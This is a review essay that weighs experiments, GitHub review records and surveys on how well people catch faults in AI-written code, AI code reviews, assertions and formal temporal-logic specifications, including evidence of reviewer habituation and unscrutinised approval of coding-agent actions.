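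Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks addressed the requirements, though they didn't check more often. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Feedback on missed errors may therefore help, but reviewers at work seldom get it so quickly, and these participants had good reason to expect another planted fault.

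The passing checks may have caused the misses, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The interviews offer some support, since one participant reported assuming that the solution was correct once the checks had passed. However, the faults that made the checks fail were much cruder, such as returning nothing at all, and participants couldn't finish until they had dealt with them. A cleaner test would give people the same subtle fault with and without a passing check. The results also include no false-alarm rate, so they can't show whether reviewers missed faults because they were too ready to accept code or because they were worse at telling faulty code from correct code.

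### Tests that people have to judge

A test can help reviewers who have to decide for themselves what its expected output should be. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this with 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities. For each of three small tasks, the researchers prepared five AI suggestions, one correct and four with bugs. Participants had to say which suggestion was correct, if any.

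Each participant used three versions of an assistant, one per task. The plain version showed all five suggestions. The pass/fail version first showed two AI-written tests, each with an input and a proposed output, and participants marked whether correct code should pass each one. It then removed the suggestions that were inconsistent with their answers. The third version hid the proposed output, so participants had to supply it.

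The average correctness score was 0.40 out of 1 with the plain version, 0.84 with the pass/fail version and 0.64 when participants supplied the output. Only the pass/fail version was significantly better than the plain one (p = 0.001). Participants also reported less mental effort with both test-based versions and didn't take significantly longer with either.

Participants may have improved because judging the tests helped them understand the task, but the tool also made the choice easier by removing one or two wrong suggestions. That raises the odds of guessing correctly from one in five to one in three or four, which is much less than the observed gain. Removing suggestions could have helped more than that if the tool removed the most tempting wrong answers. A version that showed the tests but kept all five suggestions would separate the two explanations.

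One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone agreed with the test when it proposed 0, but half of the participants who had to supply the output themselves answered 3. The proposed answer may have reminded people of the words "starting from 0", or they may have just gone along with it. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a wrong proposal of 3. In another task, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone using the pass/fail version rejected them.

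People get edge cases wrong when they write down expected outputs, which complicates the idea that reviewers should write down a few before they read a specification. Fakhoury's tool deleted correct code when its outputs didn't match people's wrong answers. A reviewer who compares her answers with the code herself would at least see the mismatch and could work out which was wrong.

### Starting from a machine's review

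In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how AI-written review comments affect human reviewers. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation. Twenty-nine people, all but one of them working developers, completed 72 reviews.

Participants wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and a third starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this complete review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told participants it was machine-generated. Participants could keep, change or delete the supplied comments and add their own.

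| | From scratch | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, average (of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's review led people to report more issues, but no more of the planted ones. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving an average of 2.2 to the planted issues, 1.8 to other issues that people found on their own and 1.6 to other issues from ChatGPT, though the two raters agreed only modestly. ChatGPT missed some serious faults, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. The machine reviews made no significant difference to people's time or confidence.

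Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers focus on the places the AI review points out and overlook the rest, which would produce omission errors. Some of the numbers support this. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and people working alone typically found half of all the planted issues. If reviewers who started from ChatGPT's reviews had found half of the issues it missed, they would have ended up with about 71%, but they ended up with 50%.

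However, ChatGPT probably caught many issues that people also find easily, in which case the total would stay close to 50% even if reviewers searched as hard as ever. The smaller number of lines is also ambiguous, because reviewers of the same program received the same list and kept most of it, so their comments overlapped automatically. Reviewers given the complete review added about 5.6 issues of their own. Those working from scratch reported 7.7, or about 5.7 after subtracting the roughly two that would have been planted. By this rough count, the complete list didn't stop people from finding other problems.

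The sample is also too small to show that ChatGPT's review had no effect on whether reviewers found the planted issues. In the study's regression, the 95% interval for that effect runs from about halving to about doubling the odds of finding one. Current systems would presumably list more of the planted issues than GPT-4 did, so the complete review is a better guide to reviewing with them. Reviewers given that review kept nearly all of it, but everything in it was correct, so this can't show whether they would also have accepted wrong comments.

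Other cues also steer reviewers. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, seeing existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have missed. A list from a machine may therefore steer people much as a list from a colleague would, but no group in Tufano's experiment received a colleague's list for comparison.

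Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code first and consult the AI's list of issues afterwards. That should keep reviewers from narrowing their attention to what the list covers, while still letting the AI add issues they missed. It wouldn't save any time, and according to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), making people engage with a task before they see an AI's answer also takes effort.

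### Whether explanations help

An explanation should help a reviewer find faults because it gives her something to compare with the code. Kaufman and Murali (2026) preregistered this prediction and tested it in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant judged whether ten AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, and each of these was meant to describe what a short function should return.

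Half of the assertions were wrong. Some had no comment, and others had an English comment that either matched the assertion exactly or differed from it by demanding too much, leaving something out, or both. The quality of the explanation could therefore vary separately from the quality of the assertion.

Comments did not significantly change how often people judged correctly overall, even when the comments were accurate, but people took longer when there was one. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions gave lower odds of a correct judgement than exact ones, about 0.58 times as high (p = 0.037). Accuracy was 54.3% with these incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment, though this comparison is only descriptive. Participants were more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005).

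One would expect this pattern from a fluency effect. An incomplete comment may also leave out the condition that is wrong, and so draw attention away from it. But the accuracy result is modest, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The null result for accurate comments seems more useful, since many teams assume that asking the AI to explain its code makes review safer.

With or without comments, participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity in signal detection terms (d′) was about 0.6, which means they could only weakly tell the two apart. They also leaned towards accepting assertions. A neutral reviewer with the same sensitivity would have caught about 62% of the wrong ones, but would also have rejected more correct ones. Participants took 97 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted an assertion and 123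 seconds when they caught the error. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy.

Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI output, or that finding an error in a logical statement may be harder than confirming a correct one. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because everyone judged AI-written assertions. Removing the motive to trust the AI can help. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) encouraged participants to distrust the AI and gave them incentives to do so, to measure whether people can spot bad output separately from whether they over-rely on it.

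*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* reports that interface cues can direct programmers to likely errors, but that in one study, highlighting code according to the probability the model assigned to each piece didn't change what people did. Such cues are presumably useful only if they point to real faults, and probability scores may not do that.

### Comparing AI code with human code

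In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) compared how programmers read AI-written and human-written code, and made an early claim that they pay less attention to AI code. He asked 21 computing students to build a text version of Minesweeper under three conditions. They worked for 20 minutes with Copilot, ten minutes typing while a human partner watched, and ten minutes watching while the partner typed. Eye-tracking data from 15 of them were usable.

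Students looked at each token (a word or symbol of code) for an average of 585 milliseconds in the Copilot session. That was 12% less than when they watched a partner type (664 milliseconds) and 16% less than when they typed alongside one (696 milliseconds). They also looked at each token less often with Copilot. Al Madi considers this a possible sign of automation bias, and he saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

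The comparison has several weaknesses. In the same amount of time, students produced about 19 lines of code with Copilot, 15 when watching a partner and 11 when typing, so each token would get less time with Copilot even if they read for as long. Someone who types code also has to look at it, and someone sitting beside a partner may feel obliged to pay attention. The reported significance is probably overstated. A gap of only six milliseconds in one measure had a p-value below 0.001 with 15 people, which suggests that the analysis treated thousands of tokens as independent observations. Finally, nobody measured whether the students missed errors.

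The code doesn't seem to have been easier to read. Five programmers who didn't know its origin rated samples from all three conditions, and the ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. If students really did look less, it was probably because of how they were working.

Khojah and colleagues recorded longer looking times, which suggests the opposite, but this evidence is inconclusive because only the label differed. Their participants were also reviewing finished files, whereas Al Madi's students were writing a program and could treat each suggestion as a small step towards it.

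Of these experiments, only Al Madi's included human-written code as a comparison. Dissanayake, Fakhoury and Kaufman and their colleagues gave all their participants AI output, or output presented as an AI's. Tufano's programs came mostly from public collections of ordinary code, and only the reviews varied.

Without a machine-written review, the developers in Tufano's control group typically missed half of the planted issues, even though the programs were short and they knew that their job was to find problems. The rates can't be compared directly, because the faults and tasks differ, but missing 61% of silent defects or 51% of wrong assertions isn't by itself a sign that AI authorship made anyone careless.

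## Review records and surveys from working projects

Researchers have begun to analyse public software projects' records of who reviewed what and when, which can show changes in reviewing habits that take too long to appear in short experiments. In one analysis that followed the same reviewers for months, people approved more agent-written changes and commented less as they gained experience. This seems to conflict with surveys, in which most reviewers say they are stricter with AI code than with human code.

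### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex, submitted to GitHub projects between January and July 2025. The projects all had at least 100 stars. The researchers kept the 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more of these pull requests, a total of 11,429 reviews.

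To see whether individual reviewers change, the researchers put each person's reviews in date order, split them at the midpoint and compared the early half with the late half. Comparing all the reviews from January with all those from July instead could have shown a rise in approvals just because more lenient people had joined in between. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

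The paper's headline figure of 14.5 percentage points is larger because it compares only the first tenth of people's reviewing histories with the last tenth.

| Measure | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
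| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |

Yu and colleagues consider the combination of more approvals, 22% fewer inline comments (remarks attached to a particular line of code) and a 3.5-fold longer wait most consistent with habituation under a growing workload. Habituated reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. This resembles the complacency seen in the cockpit experiments when an aid behaved steadily.

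The longer wait is the hardest result to interpret. GitHub records when a pull request was opened and when a review arrived, but not when the reviewer started reading. The extra ten hours could be careful reading or time in a queue. A queue seems much more likely, and in that case the figure doesn't show how closely people read the code.

The approval rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests. On GitHub, a review can approve a change, request changes or just comment, and one person can review the same pull request several times. In the first tenth, about 61% of reviews neither approved nor requested changes. If a reviewer comments twice on each pull request and then approves it, her approval rate is 33%. If she later comments only once before approving, the rate rises to 50%, although she still approves every pull request. The rise from 30.1% to 36.8% is a drop from 3.3 reviews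 per approval to 2.7, so fewer rounds of comments could account for all of it.

Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less (a correlation of −0.556), which Yu and colleagues treat as evidence of habituation. But some of this correlation probably arises because approving a change usually takes fewer comments than sending it back. Counting comments only in approving reviews would have been more informative.

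### Better agents, better use of agents, or less care

The simplest rival explanation is that the agents improved. The researchers analysed four agents separately, and all four received updates during 2025. Careful reviewers should approve better code more often.

Yu and colleagues tested this in several ways. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the date and the number of agent pull requests the person had already reviewed. The number of past reviews had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers, and the date had a positive effect for 46%. If better agents explained the trend, one would expect the date to matter more. But each reviewer's count of past reviews rises with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

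The researchers also found that the median size of agent pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers weren't simply getting smaller changes. The changes may still have become easier or better, since changes of the same size can vary widely in quality.

Another test examined whether improvement in a single agent could explain the rise in approval. Among people who had reviewed the work of more than one agent, approval rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. These similar increases make that explanation less likely, but they would also appear if all three agents had improved, and the paper describes the comparison as underpowered. Across all repeat reviewers, only Copilot had an increase clearly above zero (9.1 points, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 12.3). The estimates for Devin and Codex were 3.8 and 1.8 points, and both intervals included zero.

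Reviewers may also have learned to use the agents better. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), includes an analysis of GitHub records in which 40.1% of agent pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who had given the agent the task. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which people who reviewed AI pull requests were often steering the agent rather than inspecting its code independently. Their comments are often instructions to the agent. After a few months, these reviewers may write clearer requests and know which tasks the agent does well, so its code needs fewer corrections and they approve it sooner. Their approvals would rise and their comments fall even if they reviewed as carefully as before.

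Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely. They treat the falling number of comments as a sign that people inspected less, but this inference isn't quite right. A comment records a problem that someone decided to mention, so an equally careful reader will write fewer comments if the code has fewer problems.

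The study is also subject to selection bias because it includes only people who reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Someone who became disillusioned and stopped after six isn't in the data, while someone who came to like the agent had reason to continue. Projects that kept using agents were probably also the ones where agents worked well. Comparing reviewers with themselves removes stable differences between people, but not this bias, because whether people kept reviewing may depend on how their opinion of the agent changed. It's hard to say how large the bias is. Popular public projects may also differ from companies, where reviewers usually know the person who submits the change.

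The main evidence that reviewers didn't become lenient about everything is that their approval rate for human changes fell. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the time for human pull requests and 30.7% for agent ones. By June, the human figure had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the agent figure. This comparison covers reviewers as a group, because only 26 had enough agent reviews in both periods to track individually.

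The comparison is useful because general leniency would have raised both figures. But the nine-point fall in approvals of human code also needs an explanation. Agents may have taken over the easy changes and left people with the hard ones, or some of the "human" pull requests may have contained poor AI code. In either case, the widening gap would partly reflect what people submitted. The fall itself is uncertain, since a later paper by the same lead author reports no directional change in the human approval rate over the same months.

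Yu and colleagues didn't measure defects after merging, so none of these tests shows whether the approved code was good. If reviewers had become careless, a larger share of approved changes should have caused bugs later, whereas that share should have stayed the same or fallen if they had only learned what to trust. The researchers acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. They recommend rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval trend next to data on later defects. The last idea seems the most useful because it would provide the missing defect data, but nobody appears to have tested any of the three on these reviewers.

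### Changes in the text of comments

In the later paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed 10,104 inline comments by the same 400 reviewers to test whether habituation shows up in what reviewers write. They expected comments to become vaguer and more repetitive before approvals rose, which would have given teams an early warning. They again report a rise in approvals, but this is not an independent replication because the people and reviews are the same.

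The researchers measured the variety of words in each comment, how predictable the words were, how often it named specific code or line numbers, and whether it asked for something concrete. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience. Comments that asked a question, proposed an action or included code made up 73.3% of the total in the first tenth and 70.7% in the last. The average comment length was 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end. So reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the ones they wrote were about as long and specific as before. This is mild evidence against a general loss of care, though a habituated reviewer might easily skip a comment instead of writing a vague one.

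The researchers then used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. For each reviewer, they averaged the lists for the early comments and for the late ones and measured the distance between the two averages. The distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled the order of each reviewer's comments. They describe this as drift in reviewers' style and propose that teams could use it to monitor habituation.

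The paper shows that people's comments changed, but they could have changed for many reasons. A reviewer who moves from payment code to documentation will write about different things. Comments written close together in time are often about the same pull request, so any two periods will differ more than two random samples would. Comments on human-written code would be a good comparison, because AI could not explain the same drift there, but the paper includes no such comparison.

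Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell whether five consecutive comments came from the early or late half of a reviewer's comments. Its F1 score, which combines the share of late samples it found with the share of its "late" labels that were correct, was 0.74. Labeling every sample "late" would score 0.71, because 55% of the samples were late. The classifier's balanced accuracy was a little over 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Detecting late comments also isn't the same as detecting carelessness, since nobody had identified which reviewers were habituated.

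Changes in how technical the comments were also didn't give the early warning the researchers had hoped for. Approval tended to change first, and there was little sign of the reverse.

### Other records of review

Other studies of GitHub records have more mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Zhong and colleagues, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI code than on human code. This doesn't look like blind acceptance, but the extra rounds could mean that reviewers asked for more, that the code needed more repairs, or that an agent misunderstood a comment and had to try again. The study also compares AI code with human code, whereas *Habituation at the Gate* compares early with late reviews of AI code. Reviewers could spend more rounds on AI code than on human code and still spend fewer than they used to.

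In the records that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, agent pull requests received less discussion than human ones, even per line changed, and projects merged them several times faster. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for human pull requests.

Agarwal and colleagues say this runs opposite to the habituation result, but both results could hold. They counted whether a person had reviewed each change, while *Habituation at the Gate* examined how people behaved when they reviewed. A project could start requiring a review of every agent change and get many quick approvals. The periods also barely overlap, because the AIDev records end in July 2025, about when the share of unreviewed changes began to fall. Projects may have relaxed their reviewing at first and then tightened it.

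Agarwal and colleagues found that agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Either way of counting is defensible, because this developer didn't write the code but did ask for it and probably wants it merged.

### What reviewers say about AI pull requests

*Plausible Is Not Enough* has the largest set of matched survey answers. Researchers at the University of Saskatchewan asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Before inspecting the code, 64.9% trusted the AI pull requests less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI pull requests more. Asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI code.

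| Answer | For human pull requests | For AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mostly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mostly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block approval if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Pause review when ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

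Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests for AI code (65.0% against 52.1%), but less likely to consider passing tests a good enough reason to approve it. These answers are consistent, because an AI may have written both the code and the tests and made the same mistake in each. Nearly twice as many respondents said they would rewrite some of the logic to check it (20.5% against 11.1%), which is a sensible but slow way to address that risk.

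The differences may be exaggerated. The human version of each question always came first, on the same page as the AI version, so people could see that the researchers were interested in a contrast. Some answers were also worded differently in the two versions. The people who replied may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. The researchers emailed invitations to nearly 3,900 addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses, so fewer than 7% of the people they emailed answered.

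*Who Pays the Review Cost?* evidently reports answers from the same group, because the number of respondents, their countries and their experience all match. It adds detail but shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the first survey. Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI ones became common. They also rated how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if its automated tests passed. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a human change and 19.7% an AI one. For security-sensitive code, few were likely to accept either (8.4% for human changes and 5.4% for AI ones).

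This gap makes sense for refactoring, where the claim is that behavior hasn't changed and tests can check only a small part of that claim. But the question about AI also mentioned additional human explanation, so the researchers treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

Some survey responses suggest other explanations for the trends in the review records. Of the 200 respondents who described a change in their practices, 12 now wrote shorter, checklist-like feedback or less educational feedback on what looked like unedited AI output. One had replaced many inline comments with a single checklist, which would lower the number of inline comments even if the person read every line. Reviewers comment partly to teach a colleague, and teaching seems pointless when the author is a machine. In another question, 13.4% of respondents said they now review AI pull requests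 last. If the reviewers in AIDev did the same, it would help explain the longer waits.

### Approving what an agent does

While an agent writes code, it may also ask permission to run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service. Some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code, so a reviewer could read every changed line and never learn that the agent had opened a file of passwords.

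Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how carefully they reviewed the code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were most careful about letting the agent read secrets and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review, and least careful about internet access and connected tools (36%).

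Care in one kind of checking doesn't reliably carry over to another, but some habits did go together. People who inspected the lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve without scrutiny destructive commands, access to private data and two other types of action.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless, since heavy users are more likely both to hear about incidents and to face many requests. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but those are rough measures of exposure.

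Skipping a request can also be part of a reasonable strategy. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have switched from checking each step to watching the whole task. Someone who counted only approvals would miss the interruptions and conclude that vigilance had fallen.

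The survey has its own weaknesses. Participants could receive six dollars, and the researchers discarded 251 responses that people had finished suspiciously fast. The answers are self-reports, and people may not notice how often they approve something without thinking. Because admitting to careless approvals is mildly embarrassing, any error in the figures may well make them too low.

### What practitioners write about review

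The *3100 Opinions* in the title of Agarwal and colleagues' paper are a sample of blog posts and Reddit threads about code review from 2025 and 2026. The researchers had a language model label the claims in these documents, then built a theory of how coding agents affect review, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Counts of the claims can't show how common an opinion is among programmers, because vocal early adopters and companies selling review tools write more than others, and an AI may have written some of the posts.

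The theory is more useful as a list of possible causes. Practitioners describe a workload effect, in which more code leads people to skim, and something close to a fluency effect, in which clean, idiomatic code "can lower the reviewer's guard". But people who distrust AI code say they read it more closely and more slowly. If all of these accounts are right, the average effect across reviewers could go in either direction, depending on how busy and how suspicious they are.

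Agarwal and colleagues also describe a loop that neither approval rates nor survey answers would capture. A reviewer who skims a change doesn't learn how that part of the program works. When the next change to it arrives, she understands less of the code and is less able to find a fault, even if she reads carefully. On this account, a month of shallow review could still do harm long after she had returned to careful reading. The idea is plausible, but they present the theory as a set of claims to test and haven't tested it.

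### Stated caution and recorded approvals

Most surveyed reviewers say they are stricter with AI code, yet the reviewers in AIDev approved more of it over time and commented less. This may be because they are different people. The Saskatchewan researchers recruited some respondents from projects in AIDev, so the two groups may overlap, but the survey was anonymous and nobody has matched a person's answers to their reviews. People who worry about AI code may also be more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

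Timing could also explain part of the gap between the survey answers and the review records. In January 2025, reviewers approved agent changes less often than human ones, as the survey answers would suggest, and their approval rate rose later. But timing doesn't explain the whole gap, because 78.2% of the respondents had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests, the minimum for the habituation study. If experience made people relax, the more experienced respondents should have expressed noticeably more trust. They expressed only slightly more, and the typical respondent in every experience group still rated AI code one point lower on the five-point scale. Either experience has little effect on trust, or people can become less careful without changing their opinions.

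Workload is a better explanation. A reviewer answering a questionnaire about one pull request may sincerely say that she would reason through the critical cases. At work she has thirty to review and may not have time to do that for each one. Wu and colleagues surveyed agent users, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce.

Another possible explanation is that reviewers notice fewer problems in AI code. The question about blocking asked people to imagine that one part of a change was probably not wrong but that they couldn't verify it in time. This assumes that the reviewer has noticed the doubtful part, which she may not do when the code is smooth and plausible. Suppose a reviewer matches the survey percentages, blocking 43.9% of the AI changes she has doubts about and 19.4% of the human ones. If she has doubts about 10 of every 100 AI changes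 and 30 of every 100 human changes, she will block about four AI changes and six human ones. She will let more AI changes through even though she applies a much stricter rule to them. In that case, asking reviewers to be stricter would achieve little, because they are already strict about the problems they see.

Neither the records nor the surveys show how many errors reviewers caught or missed. An approval rate can rise because reviewers miss more faults or because there are fewer to find, and reviewers who say they demand more evidence may not catch more faults. Neither source can separate the possible causes of a difference, either. The agent pull requests in AIDev differed from the human ones in authorship, style and probably the kind of work they contained. Survey respondents were presumably thinking of real AI pull requests, so their lower trust could be a response to the AI label or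 to bad code they remember.

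## Experiments on people who check formal specifications

People miss many errors in formal specifications even when no AI is involved. In the two experiments that measured this most directly, participants did only somewhat better than guessing. A reviewer who approves a faulty specification from an AI might therefore have approved the same one from a colleague. No experiment seems to have compared the two cases, so most of the evidence concerns how well people check specifications in general.

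### Checking the rules for a game

Robotics researchers often justify using formal specifications by saying that people can interpret them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on people. They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, mostly members of the public but also some specialists contacted through formal methods research groups.

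The participants checked rules for a simulated blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. The team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red agents, which never move. Each problem showed a starting map and a specification, and the participant had to decide whether *every* plan that satisfied the specification would win.

The researchers wrote the specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of linear temporal logic that deals with measured quantities, such as distance, and with stretches of time. G[a,b] ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment from a to b. F[a,b] ("finally") means that it holds at one or more moments in that period. An invented specification for a game like this one might be:

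G[0,30] (distance to red > 1) ∧ F[0,20] (distance to flag < 1)

In plain English, the blue agent must stay more than one space from red throughout steps 0 to 30, and must be at the flag at some point in steps 0 to 20. The specification is invalid because an agent can follow these rules by walking to the flag and staying there, without ever bringing it home. This is easy to miss because it's easy to picture an agent that follows the rules and wins. Adding F[20,30] (agent at home) would fix the specification.

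Real specifications are often harder to read. Siu and colleagues quote a "simple case" that a program had learned from data, (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C), where A is G[470,491] (z < 1.69), B is G[473,490] (v ≥ 3.31) and C is F[473,491] (y < 10.54). It means that either z stays below 1.69 and v stays at or above 3.31 throughout their respective intervals, or z doesn't stay below 1.69 and y is below 10.54 at least once. ¬A is easy to misread because it only requires z to reach 1.69 at some point, not to stay there.

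Each participant judged 30 problems, drawn at random from a set of 60. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because some plans that satisfied it would lose. The researchers paid a small bonus for each correct answer. On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

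The average participant did better than random guessing, which would score about 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The researchers presented the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference to accuracy either, though all the formulas were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

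Familiarity with formal methods was modestly correlated with accuracy (ρ = 0.279). The researchers classed thirteen participants as familiar, after lowering some people's self-ratings (a few thought that everyday arithmetic was formal logic). Education was a significant predictor in the main regression, but its correlation with accuracy was not significant when tested separately (p = 0.079). Participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong.

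### Affirmation bias

Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but they were wrong more than half the time about invalid ones, which allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented example above, such a person would picture the agent that brings the flag home and never think of the one that stays put.

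An affirmation bias is a lenient response criterion, but leniency alone doesn't explain the overall accuracy of 45%. Since about half of the specifications were valid, someone who couldn't tell valid ones from invalid ones would still get about 50% right, however lenient they were. For example, someone who says "valid" 70% of the time at random gets 70% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones right, which averages to 50%.

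This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because they got no credit for rejecting an invalid specification for the wrong reason. Calculating their sensitivity would require knowing how often this happened, but it would have to be very common to hide good judgement. If, for example, participants accepted 60% of valid specifications and rejected 30% of invalid ones for the right reason, they would need to have rejected another 47% of the invalid ones for the wrong reason to reach a sensitivity (d′) of 1. Sensitivity was therefore probably low as well.

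Real reviewers might do better than these participants, most of whom were new to the logic, because they would usually know the system and have tools to simulate it. They might do worse because they often have to interpret vague requirements, whereas the aim of the game was completely clear. Invalid specifications may also be rarer at work, and if reviewers respond to rare flaws as people do in visual searches, they would approve specifications more readily.

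### Asking people to show their work

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them explore further might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 adults and a similar game, in which an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to its opponents. This time there were only two possible answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

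One group only judged the specifications. Participants in the other two groups had to draw example plans before answering: three that satisfied the specification and won if they called it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost if they called it invalid. In one of these two groups, software rejected any plan that didn't satisfy the specification.

Average accuracy was 62% without examples, 66% with them, and 67% with examples and feedback, and the differences were not significant. Drawing the plans roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The researchers excluded eight participants who had given up, so these scores come from people who were making an effort. Hurley and colleagues point out that this accuracy would be unacceptable for most practical uses.

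With two possible answers, an accuracy of 65% corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.8 for a reviewer with a neutral criterion. This is low, and close to the d′ of 0.6 for the programmers who judged AI-written assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

Affirmation bias was less consistent. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the specification was valid. Their rules may have counteracted the bias in two groups, because participants needed one plan to call a specification invalid but three to call it valid. The group without examples had no such incentive, though, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate bias. The evidence is stronger for low sensitivity than for a general habit of saying yes.

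The example plans may help explain why extra work didn't help. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the specification they were supposed to follow. When the specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have supplied plans that followed it. They seem to have understood the rules well enough to find winning plans, but to have missed the losing ones. Some people who correctly answered "invalid" supplied a losing plan that broke the specification, which isn't a counterexample, so they may have been right for the wrong reason.

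One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant then checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software show them plans that barely satisfy the specification. Neither suggestion was tested in these experiments. But Fakhoury's programmers did much better when a tool chose the test cases for them, which is some reason to think that people's own examples are a poor way to find what they have overlooked.

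### Common misreadings of temporal logic

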